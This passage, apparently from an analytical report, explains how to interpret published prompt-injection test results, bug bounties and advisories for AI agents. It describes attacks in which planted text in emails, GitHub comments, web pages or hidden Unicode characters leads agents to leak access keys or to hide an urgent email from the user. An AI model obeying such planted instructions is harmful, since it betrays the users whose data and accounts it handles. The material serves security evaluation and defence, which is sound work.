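Developers were arguably right to spend little at first. Researchers demonstrated many attacks, but known losses were small. Microsoft said that nobody had used EchoLeak against its customers, and Google found little sign in early 2026 that criminals had adopted the published techniques. According to Google, attackers also consider whether an attack is worthwhile. Injections seemed difficult, and the compromised systems often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably.

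The Gordon–Loeb model supports this case. With the α and β used above, the best additional spending is zero whenever the expected loss is $100,000 or less. A team whose chatbot could only answer questions about a shop's opening hours might well have estimated a smaller loss than that. Spending on prompt injection would also have left less money for defending against stolen passwords and other attacks that were already costing companies a great deal.

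But known losses understate the total, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak may never find out about it. The developer's own loss may also have been small only because customers would have borne most of the damage. The argument also applies better to expensive measures than to cheap ones. Leaving out an unnecessary tool costs almost nothing while a team is designing a product, but removing it costs much more once customers depend on it.

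The case also weakens as products gain access to tools and data. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani wrote that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk, while an agent that can send email, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target. Suppose a new version of the shop's chatbot can issue refunds and read customers' accounts, so a successful attack does ten times as much damage. If the target's higher value also makes an attack twice as likely, the expected loss rises from $100,000 to $2 million. The best amount to spend on security rises from zero to $347,000, even though the model is no easier to fool.

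By this reasoning, a developer whose summariser still can't send anything doesn't have to raise its budget in 2026, because the product remains a poor target. Low spending on Microsoft 365 Copilot was hard to defend even in 2023, since the product could read a company's mail and files from launch. A team that gives an assistant new powers should redo its estimate before release, because the old budget was for a product that could do less harm.

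## How to read a developer's own test results

Customers seldom learn what a developer spent on security, but they can sometimes read its test results. The most detailed results are in system cards, which model providers publish with new models to report how they tested them. The numbers are easy to misread. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic published the results of an automated attacker that had tried to hijack its new model, Claude Opus 5, during coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 0.56 percent of its 8,000 attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or almost a third.

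### Seven questions about a published figure

A reader can work out what most figures mean by asking seven questions. The first is which surface the developer tested, because a figure for the wrong surface isn't worth examining further.

1. Which surface did the tester attack? A surface is a setting where the model meets untrusted content, such as a browser, a coding tool or an inbox.
2. Were the attacks static or adaptive? A static test uses a list of attacks written beforehand, and Nasr and colleagues showed how little a good result on such a list proves.
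3. Which model did the attacker adapt to? Attacks tuned on last year's model may miss the weaknesses of this year's. It also matters whether the provider trained the new model against the same attacker.
4. How many attempts did the attacker get? A rate after one attempt can look harmless when the rate after a hundred does not.
5. Does the rate count attempts or scenarios? The two can differ enormously, as they do for Opus 5.
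6. Which safeguards were on? Some figures describe the model alone, and others describe it with classifiers and checks around it.
7. Does the buyer get those safeguards? They may be on by default, optional, or available only in the provider's own products.

Testers also differ in what they count as a success. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an injection succeeds only if it extracts sensitive information from conversations the attacker has never seen. That is much harder than getting an assistant to add "pineapple" to a summary, so a product could do well on Google's test and still follow many injections with easier goals.

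### Claude Opus 5 on three surfaces

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers most of these questions. The attacker in the coding test was Shade, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through automated search, reinforcement learning and human guidance. It had 200 attempts at each scenario. The 0.56 percent applies to the model alone, with extended thinking switched on so that it reasons at length before acting. Adding probes, which flag suspicious content before the model acts on it, reduced successful attacks to 0.18 percent of attempts and 4 of the 40 scenarios.

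The rate per attempt is more useful when an attack reaches many targets once each. If an attacker plants an injection in a public code package and 10,000 coding agents each read it once, a 0.56 percent success rate would mean about 56 hijacked agents. But an attacker who wants one particular company's code can keep trying, and then the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts is a better guide.

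Anthropic tuned Shade on earlier models, using the same 40 scenarios as the test, and then ran it on Opus 5 without adapting it to that model. With Gemini, Shi and colleagues found a large gap between old attacks carried over to a new model and attacks adapted to it. Opus 5 may have no such gap, but we can't tell from the 0.56 percent rate. On the other hand, real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact tasks their victim will run, and Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker "deliberately permissive". The lack of adaptation may make the rate too low, while practice on the test scenarios makes it too high, and the published numbers aren't enough to work out which effect is larger.

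Anthropic also ran tests on a desktop, where the model operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing, and in a browser. The table shows results for Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models with extended thinking and no safeguards. The first number in each cell is the share of attack attempts that succeeded, and the second is the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and desktop tests but only ten in the browser.

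| Model | Coding | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |

The models rank differently on each surface. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding but about eight times worse in the browser. A customer who chose Mythos 5 for a browser agent based on its coding result would have picked almost the weakest of the four models.

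Small differences between scenario counts mean little. Mythos 5 failed in 11 coding scenarios with probes on and in 8 without protection, probably because the attacker had better luck in the run with probes, not because the probes weakened the model. The gap between Opus 5's 13 scenarios and Sonnet 5's 7 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

### What zero out of 129 proves

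For the browser test, Anthropic ran its models in its own agent product, Claude Cowork. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and a program checked whether each one had worked. The models had not seen any of the 129 web environments during training. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the environments. None succeeded with auto mode, which supplements the probes on incoming content with a classifier on outgoing actions. The Decoder covered that result in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

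A short calculation shows how much the zero can rule out. Let p be the share of all such scenarios in which the attacker would succeed within ten attempts. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, the chance of seeing no success in any of them would be

(1 − p)^129.

If the true attack success rate were 2.3 percent, the test would have had about a 5 percent chance of recording no successful attacks. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians call 2.3 percent the upper 95 percent bound. A true rate of 2 percent could also have produced a clean result. At that rate, a company whose agents ran into 1,000 scenarios of this kind would suffer 20 successful attacks on average.

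When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of scenarios gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. For the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, which had 72 scenarios and no successful attacks, the bound is about 4 percent. Any other result requires the full calculation. For the desktop test, where Opus 5 failed in one of 14 scenarios, that gives a bound of about 30 percent, so we can't tell from that test whether the weakness is rare or fairly common.

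Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and it made sure that the model always saw the attack. In ordinary use, an agent might never scroll down to the malicious text, so the real rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because attackers will think of websites and tricks that the red-teamers did not. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but it doesn't say whether the red-teamers revised their attacks after watching auto mode block them, as an attacker who can install Claude Cowork and practise on it would.

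Most of Opus 4.8's protection came from auto mode. About 406 of the 1,290 attempts on that model succeeded without safeguards, and only one succeeded with auto mode. For Opus 5, the number fell from about 48 to none. If auto mode stopped the same proportion of otherwise successful attacks on both models, the expected number of successes against Opus 5 would be about 0.1, so zero was likely. A customer therefore can't conclude from the difference between one and zero that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 with auto mode on. Because auto mode made both models hard to attack, a buyer has good reason to find out whether the product includes it.

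Auto mode is optional in Claude Cowork, but every user gets the probes. Neither of the two published configurations covers a Cowork user who declines auto mode and so has the model with probes only. That user's rate probably lies between zero and 3.70 percent. Anthropic also doesn't report with these results how many harmless actions auto mode blocked, although several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested made agents much less useful.

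Safeguards can also vary widely in how well they work. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. A customer who asked only whether the original extension had safeguards would have been truthfully told yes, even though those safeguards barely lowered the success rate.

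### Fifteen attempts instead of one

Anthropic also compared its models with competitors' on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which builds on a public competition where attackers beat all 13 models (Dziemian, 2026). The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, desktop work and other tools, and an attack succeeds if it causes irreversible harm, such as stealing data or making a payment. Anthropic selected 1,130 attacks that had already worked on several models, so the test is static, although the attackers adapted their attacks when writing them.

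One attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 = 0.38, or 38 percent.

Anthropic reports 20.0 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attacker has a 14 percent chance of success on each attempt at 22 out of 100 scenarios, and can never break the other 78. A single attempt at a random scenario would then succeed 3.1 percent of the time. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have broken about 90 percent of the weak ones and none of the rest, or roughly 20 of the 100. The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but any spread in difficulty has this effect, because many of the later attempts go to weak scenarios the attacker has already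 broken or to strong ones that keep resisting.

In the Opus 5 desktop results, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time. No attack worked in the other 13, so the average of 0.54 percent doesn't match the success rate in any scenario.

Earlier Claude models show the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rates for ten and 100 attempts would have been about 38 and 99 percent. That estimate is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, presumably because the attacker had used up most of the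 easy scenarios by then. A persistent attacker still kept finding new ones, though, and a customer who saw only the rate for one attempt could not have known how high it would go.

An average rate may therefore greatly understate or overstate a buyer's own risk. If the buyer's inbox assistant resembles one of the weak scenarios in the example, each injection attempt has a 14 percent chance of succeeding, rather than the average 3.1 percent. A provider could help by publishing the rate for each scenario with a short description of the task.

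Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in Anthropic's comparison, at 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5 percent within 15. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but its treatment of safeguards probably didn't favour its own models. It tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The choice of attacks could matter more. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable because some of the attacks were developed against that model.

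### What four companies disclosed

In spring 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about prompt injection. Only Anthropic, in its card for Opus 4.8, broke its results down by surface. Outsiders can see from that breakdown that the model was far weaker in a browser than in a coding tool, a difference that a single overall average would have hidden.

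OpenAI published a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The previous score was 0.998. The score is the share of attacks that failed, so the share that succeeded rose from 0.2 to 3.7 percent, or about eighteenfold. Readers can answer only the first two of the seven questions from the score alone. It covers connectors and comes from known attacks, so it can't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

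Anthropic was already breaking down results by surface and attempt count before Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts in a coding environment failed. On a desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those last two rates match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14, and the Opus 5 card also has 14 desktop scenarios.

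Across the three cards, the coding rate goes from zero for Opus 4.6 to 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 and then down to 0.56 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic may have used harder scenarios or a stronger attacker by the time it tested Opus 4.8, so the rise is not enough to conclude that the model was worse than its predecessor. Comparisons between models are safest within a single card, where the tester has run all of them on the same version of the test.

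### GPT-6 Astra's four kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) drops the connectors test because recent models pass it almost every time. OpenAI now relies on GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 percent of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, and Astra resisted 99.79 percent. The attack success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, roughly an eighteenth of what it had been.

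The improvement was smaller on Gray Swan's benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by about two-thirds, from 27.0 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra. Part of the difference between the two tests may come from how they count. Another part probably comes from OpenAI's use of GPT-Red to train its models, which means Astra had been trained against the same kind of attacker that later tested it. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, but it doesn't mention doing this for prompt injection. The Gray Swan result is therefore better evidence of how Astra handles an unfamiliar attacker, although that test is static.

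A third result is in the card's alignment section. OpenAI placed agents in a browsing task where they could find a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve unauthorised access. OpenAI treats this as a test of communication between agents, but it is also a test of indirect prompt injection, because the harmful instructions are planted in content that the model reads. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to make failure more likely. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, followed them in 11 percent of the runs where it found the board.

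Sol's failure rate was 3.77 percent on one OpenAI test and 52 percent on another. A failure rate always depends on the set of attacks used, so Sol has no single "true" rate. A buyer who reads only the section headed "Prompt Injection" would miss the 52 percent figure.

The fourth kind of evidence is test results for the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their results on OpenAI's indirect test, and Anthropic's card gives those on Gray Swan's benchmark.

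| Model | OpenAI's test (% of attempts that succeeded) | Gray Swan's benchmark, run by Anthropic (% success within 15 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94 | 43.9 |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. Luna looks most resistant on OpenAI's test and least resistant on Gray Swan's, where it failed more than twice as often as Sol. Attempt counts alone are unlikely to explain a complete reversal. OpenAI's training may have worked equally well on all three against GPT-Red, while only the larger gap in ability shows against attacks written by people. But the published results don't test this, and a buyer would do better to prefer whichever test more closely resembles the product they intend to use.

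### Comparing Astra with Claude and Gemini

Astra's 8.5 percent and Opus 5's 2.0 percent are not directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts. OpenAI reported results on 1,810 attacks and Anthropic on 1,130. Sol's rate on the two versions was 27.0 percent in OpenAI's card and 20.0 percent in Anthropic's. The change of version alone may explain that seven-point difference, which is larger than the 6.5-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.

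Sol can still serve as a rough common reference. Opus 5 failed a tenth as often as Sol on one version, and Astra failed about a third as often as Sol on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 resisted this type of attack better, especially since Astra had safeguards on and Opus 5 did not. The evidence is weak, though, because the extra attacks in OpenAI's version may have been especially effective against one company's models.

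Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. In its summary, Anthropic says the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports, but also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Outsiders no longer have to rely on providers for every comparison. In late 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with its own test results for 78 models. It keeps the test questions private so that providers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest prompt injection rates, at 2.3 and 2.5 percent within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. At the other end was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download,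 at 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The tracker avoids one of the main problems with Anthropic's comparison because the companies whose models lead the ranking didn't run the tests. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. But it offers its own hardened models, called Cygnet, and has business ties to some of the companies it ranks. Anthropic uses its Shade tool, and Nvidia helped it develop 12 of the tracker's tests. Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, which is some reassurance. The tracker uses a newer version of the benchmark, so Argon's 2.3 percent doesn't mean it is weaker than Opus 5 was in July.

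The models that score best can also look less secure on a different test. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* attacks models during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, the firm that found the image flaw in OpenAI's logs, claims that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. This doesn't fit with Gray Swan's 2.5 percent, which means that some of its attacks succeeded too. PromptArmor also sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results. Still, companies use agents for work that is closer to long tasks with many documents than to a short scenario, so PromptArmor's successes are a reason not to treat 2.5 percent as an upper limit.

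These companies are also the ones that publish something. Much safety testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A customer can criticise Anthropic's choice of scenarios because Anthropic described them. Buyers should not favour a provider that publishes only a single reassuring sentence just because it has given critics nothing to examine.

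### Why a model's score does not carry over to a product

All of these results concern models, or models inside the provider's own products. Most customers buy a product that another developer has built around one of these models. Suppose the developer of the inbox assistant switches to Claude Opus 5 and advertises that it uses a model with a 2.0 percent attack success rate. That would be true of the model on one benchmark, but the assistant's rate could be very different.

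The assistant has its own tools and reads email, whereas Anthropic tested coding, desktops and browsers. A model's resistance can vary widely between surfaces, as Mythos 5's did between coding and browsing and Gemini 2.5's did between emails and calendar invitations. The assistant's developer also decides how to present each email to the model. Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed crude injections more often when they received web pages as plain text, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows that the assistant strips the formatting from its emails.

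Settings also affect the results, and not predictably. In the coding test, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards when extended thinking was on, and 17.44 percent when it was off. In the browser test, thinking had the opposite effect, with a rate of 31.5 percent when it was on and 17.8 percent when it was off. A developer who turns thinking off to save money could make the product weaker or stronger, and would have to test it to find out.

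Even the model's name may not identify which model the product uses. "GPT-5.6" covers Sol, Terra and Luna, and Luna's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was more than twice Sol's. Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so an email that looks easy could reach the weaker one. A developer may also replace the model after a customer signs the contract, and the old score would no longer apply.

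Auto mode is a safeguard in Anthropic's products, and the customers of a developer that buys only access to the model may not get the same protection. Until the developer has checked, 3.70 percent is a better starting estimate for a browser agent than zero. A developer that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers has to supply every safeguard itself. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch, as relayed by iAfrica, that anyone hosting an open model themselves would want to know that it behaves reasonably by default. With a model that fails 94.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, nearly all of the protection would have to come from the developer's own code.

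A product can also be safer than its model, like the version of the inbox assistant whose code lets nothing out. A model that agreed to leak the inbox would count as broken in that scenario on Gray Swan's benchmark, but this product's code would block the leak. So a developer that uses a weaker model may have a good answer to a customer's concerns if it can name the code that stops the harm. Its provider's benchmark score is not enough, because it doesn't come from a test of the developer's product.

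## What bug bounties, advisories and outside researchers reveal

Outsiders also attack finished products, and their findings can reach the public through bug bounties, security advisories and independent tests. The developer has a good deal of control over the first two, because it decides which reports to pay for and usually whether to tell customers about a flaw it has fixed.

### What the bounties pay for

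A bounty's written scope affects what researchers look for, because few will spend two weeks on a flaw that earns them nothing. The table compares the rules of OpenAI (2026), Anthropic and Google (2023) with those in *Program Scope* from 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in AI models and apps generally. A dash means the rules or the announcement give no amount.

| Programme | Does prompt injection count? | What the reporter must show | Stated payment |
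|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Yes, if a third party wrote the text | A harmful action or a leak of the user's data, in at least half of attempts | — |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not mentioned by name | A reproducible fault in code or infrastructure | $100 if the report only leads to a change in documentation |
| Google, October 2023 | Yes | A hidden change to the victim's account or assets, or an effect on decisions about the victim | — |
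| 0DIN | Yes, in apps | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution | $500 to $15,000 by severity |

Google's rules are three years old, so researchers should check the current programme before relying on them. Microsoft applied a similar test to Rehberger's invisible characters in Copilot, opening a case only after he had used them to steal email.

OpenAI's scope is the clearest about prompt injection, but its 50 percent rule excludes attacks that matter. An email that hijacks an inbox assistant one time in ten doesn't qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 users would expect to hijack about 100 assistants. OpenAI has a practical reason to set a threshold, because its staff can't easily reproduce a rare failure or confirm a fix.

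Anthropic's scope is harder to interpret. It covers code and infrastructure but excludes problems with the model's responses, such as jailbreaks. A researcher who gets Claude Code to run a command without the user's approval has found a fault in code. But if a malicious email gets Claude to forward a message, Anthropic could regard that as a model response and pay nothing, although the victim may lose just as much. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* doesn't clearly cover this case either, because it pays for universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to break its provider's rules whatever the request.

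Customers can learn of a known weakness from the same policy. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broader fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's approval box, and it warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of them as duplicates. Anthropic also treats flaws in beta features as less important for the first month after release, which gives researchers less reason to examine a feature when it is newest.

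A small developer may not have the staff to run its own bounty, but it can help sponsor someone else's. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, and other model providers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty run by Gray Swan, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The bounty covers indirect injection against production agent harnesses, the code that turns a model into a working agent.

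### What silence from a bounty means

A developer may announce that its bounty has received no valid reports of prompt injection. How reassuring this is depends on how many people looked. Suppose a skilled researcher has a 1 percent chance per day of finding a serious flaw in a hardened product and a 20 percent chance in a neglected one. After ten days of searching, the chance of having found nothing is

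0.99^10 = 0.90 for the hardened product, and 0.80^10 = 0.11 for the neglected one.

A customer who began with even odds should now be about 89 percent confident that the product is hardened, but if nobody searched, the odds are still even. These numbers are invented, but any developer that wants credit for a clean bounty record should publish how many people took part, how many reports they sent and how much it would have paid.

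For a well-tested product, outsiders should be able to find a bug bounty that covers prompt injection through content the model reads, a record of payments, and researchers' write-ups of increasingly difficult attacks. A neglected product may have only a contact address, or a bounty that excludes the model's behavior.

### Anthropic's live injection bounty

Anthropic has also paid people to attack its models directly. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a week-long contest hosted by Gray Swan. Expert red-teamers competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios covering coding, desktop work and other tools, without knowing which model they were attacking.

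Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did best, with 0.19 percent of attempts succeeding against each. The rate was 1.41 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6, 3.08 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 6.66 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29 percent for the worst model in the contest. As in its benchmark comparison, Anthropic removed the product safeguards only from its own models.

The 0.19 percent is the share of all valid attempts that succeeded, which can be much lower than the chance that a finished attack will work. Each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so someone who failed 50 times and then found a text that worked every time would add one success to 51 attempts. An automated attacker that can repeat its successes will get a much higher rate. On coding tasks, 0.41 percent of the contestants' attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with 7.03 percent for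 Shade, which had also practised on its scenarios.

Anthropic released Opus 5 before running a bounty contest on it. In the model's July 2026 system card, the company said it was still setting up the contest and would add the results later. Customers will need those results because the earlier contests don't show how well Opus 5 resists people who adapt their attacks to it.

### Why many repairs get no CVE

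When a developer fixes a flaw, it can publish an advisory that explains the problem and lists the affected versions. The advisory usually includes a CVE identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign identifiers for particular products, and many large software companies are the authority for their own. When a researcher reports a flaw in one of these companies' products, the company itself decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, assigns an identifier and publishes a record.

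The system developed around software that customers install, where they need to know if the version they are running is dangerous. If the flaw is on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can fix it overnight without customers installing anything, so many vendors see no need for an identifier. They can still assign one, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, and it is useful because customers can then check their records for signs that data was stolen before the fix.

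The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of security. An assistant with a dozen CVEs may belong to a company that invites researchers to test it and publishes what they find. An assistant with none may be very secure, may run entirely on servers that its developer fixes without announcing it, or may have attracted no attention. The content of the advisories is more informative. Advisories for a well-tested product should name the affected versions and explain what the fix covers, and later ones should describe different kinds of attack. Advisories for a neglected product, if there are any, may keep describing the same vulnerability.

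### Three bounties and no advisories

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code, and its Actions service runs automated jobs when a project changes. Developers can use Actions to have an AI agent review each proposed change. The agent reads text that strangers may have written, and the job it runs in holds passwords and access keys.

The researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University attacked three AI agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. They put instructions in places such as comments and the titles of proposed changes, and the agents revealed access keys and other secrets. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid Guan but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE.

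BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates of the reports and the companies' responses. Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic on 17 October 2025, and the company released a fix and paid him $100 after 39 days. Google received its report on 29 October and paid $1,337 after 83 days, though The Next Web describes that amount as undisclosed. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, received a report on 8 February 2026. It had to reopen the case before it deployed a fix and paid $500 on 4 March.

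All three companies accepted that there was a problem, and Anthropic and GitHub fixed it within six weeks. Their failure to publish advisories is harder to defend. These agents run inside customers' own projects, and a customer can set a project to stay on one version. Guan told The Register, in an interview that ThreatCluster reposted, that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. Advisories are meant to warn such users. Once a fix is available, customers who don't hear of it face most of the risk of attack even without an advisory, which weakens any objection that publishing one would help attackers.

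The payments also suggest vendors' priorities. Anthropic's $100 would hardly cover a day of a specialist's time, and is less than the $150 a month that Proofpoint saw criminals charging for injection tools. Anthropic's current rules classify flaws in GitHub Actions as "non-core" unless the researcher can show that they affect something more important, although a stolen access key can be very important to the customer who owns it.

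Disclosure had improved by August 2026, at least at Anthropic. At the Black Hat security conference, researchers showed that a single malicious GitHub issue, a public report of a bug, could take over coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, all three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic issued several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Anthropic had not assigned a CVE to the earlier flaw, so anyone who only counted CVEs would wrongly conclude that Claude Code had become less secure between the two episodes.

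Researchers' own reports can fill some of the gaps that vendors leave. The security firm Koi found that attackers could send instructions to Anthropic's Chrome extension as though the user had typed them. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that Anthropic confirmed the flaw within 24 hours and fixed it in 20 days. Oasis Security (2026) described a chain of flaws that led from a fake search result to a Claude page with hidden instructions already filled in. It said Anthropic had fixed the injection but was still working on the other flaws. Customers could use that information to decide whether to wait for the remaining fixes.

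### Google and the invisible characters

Sometimes a vendor decides that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability. The Unicode character standard includes characters that most programs don't display but a model can still read. An attacker can use them to hide text in an email or invitation that looks normal to its recipient, a trick known as ASCII smuggling.

The security firm FireTail tested Google's Gemini for ASCII smuggling, in which an attacker hides text that the model reads but the user can't see. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar attack in which the victim sees an event with a harmless title such as "Meeting", but Gemini also reads the hidden text when it describes the event. The attacker can use this to give the victim false details about who organised the meeting. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines.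 By 8 October, Google had decided not to fix it, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025).

BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasons for not fixing the flaw. Google says the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person, and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". This reasoning has some merit, because anyone can send an invitation with a visible lie in it, and the user still has to believe the lie and act on it.

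But here the screen shows one thing and the assistant reports another, so even a careful user can't catch the lie by checking the original invitation, as they could with a visible one. People also have reason to trust an assistant that seems to be reading from their own calendar. A fix seems to have been feasible, since FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the trick, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. Google also had plenty of warning, because Rehberger's attack on Copilot, public since 2024, used the same kind of characters.

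Google's refusal also shows how much a written scope leaves to interpretation. Its 2023 rules accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect the victim. A false calendar entry could qualify if those decisions include the user's own. Anthropic also excludes social engineering from its bounty. An injection that harms users by misleading them may therefore earn no bounty and leave no public record, even when everyone agrees that it works.

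### A contest with 464 attackers

Unlike most bounties and advisories, a public contest can count failed attacks as well as successful ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan hosted with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded.

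There were 41 scenarios: 15 in coding, 8 on a desktop and 18 with other tools. In each, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant wrote the text for one place an attacker might control. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, then leave it out of the summary.

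In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. The published success rates therefore leave out many attacks in which the agent carried out the action but then mentioned it, even though a user who learns of a payment afterward may still lose the money. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24 percent of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed the second check, so its published rate of 0.5 percent implies that the agent carried out the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts.

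Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. The rates were 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K2. General ability doesn't explain the order. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, and across all the models Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between ability and attack success, which could easily be due to chance.

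Opus 4.5 looks less secure when the results are counted by scenario. Participants beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent), excluding four from a preliminary round. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 320 per scenario. For all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the contest ended, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes.

### Which attacks transfer

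Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. About half worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, while 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5. Sixteen percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

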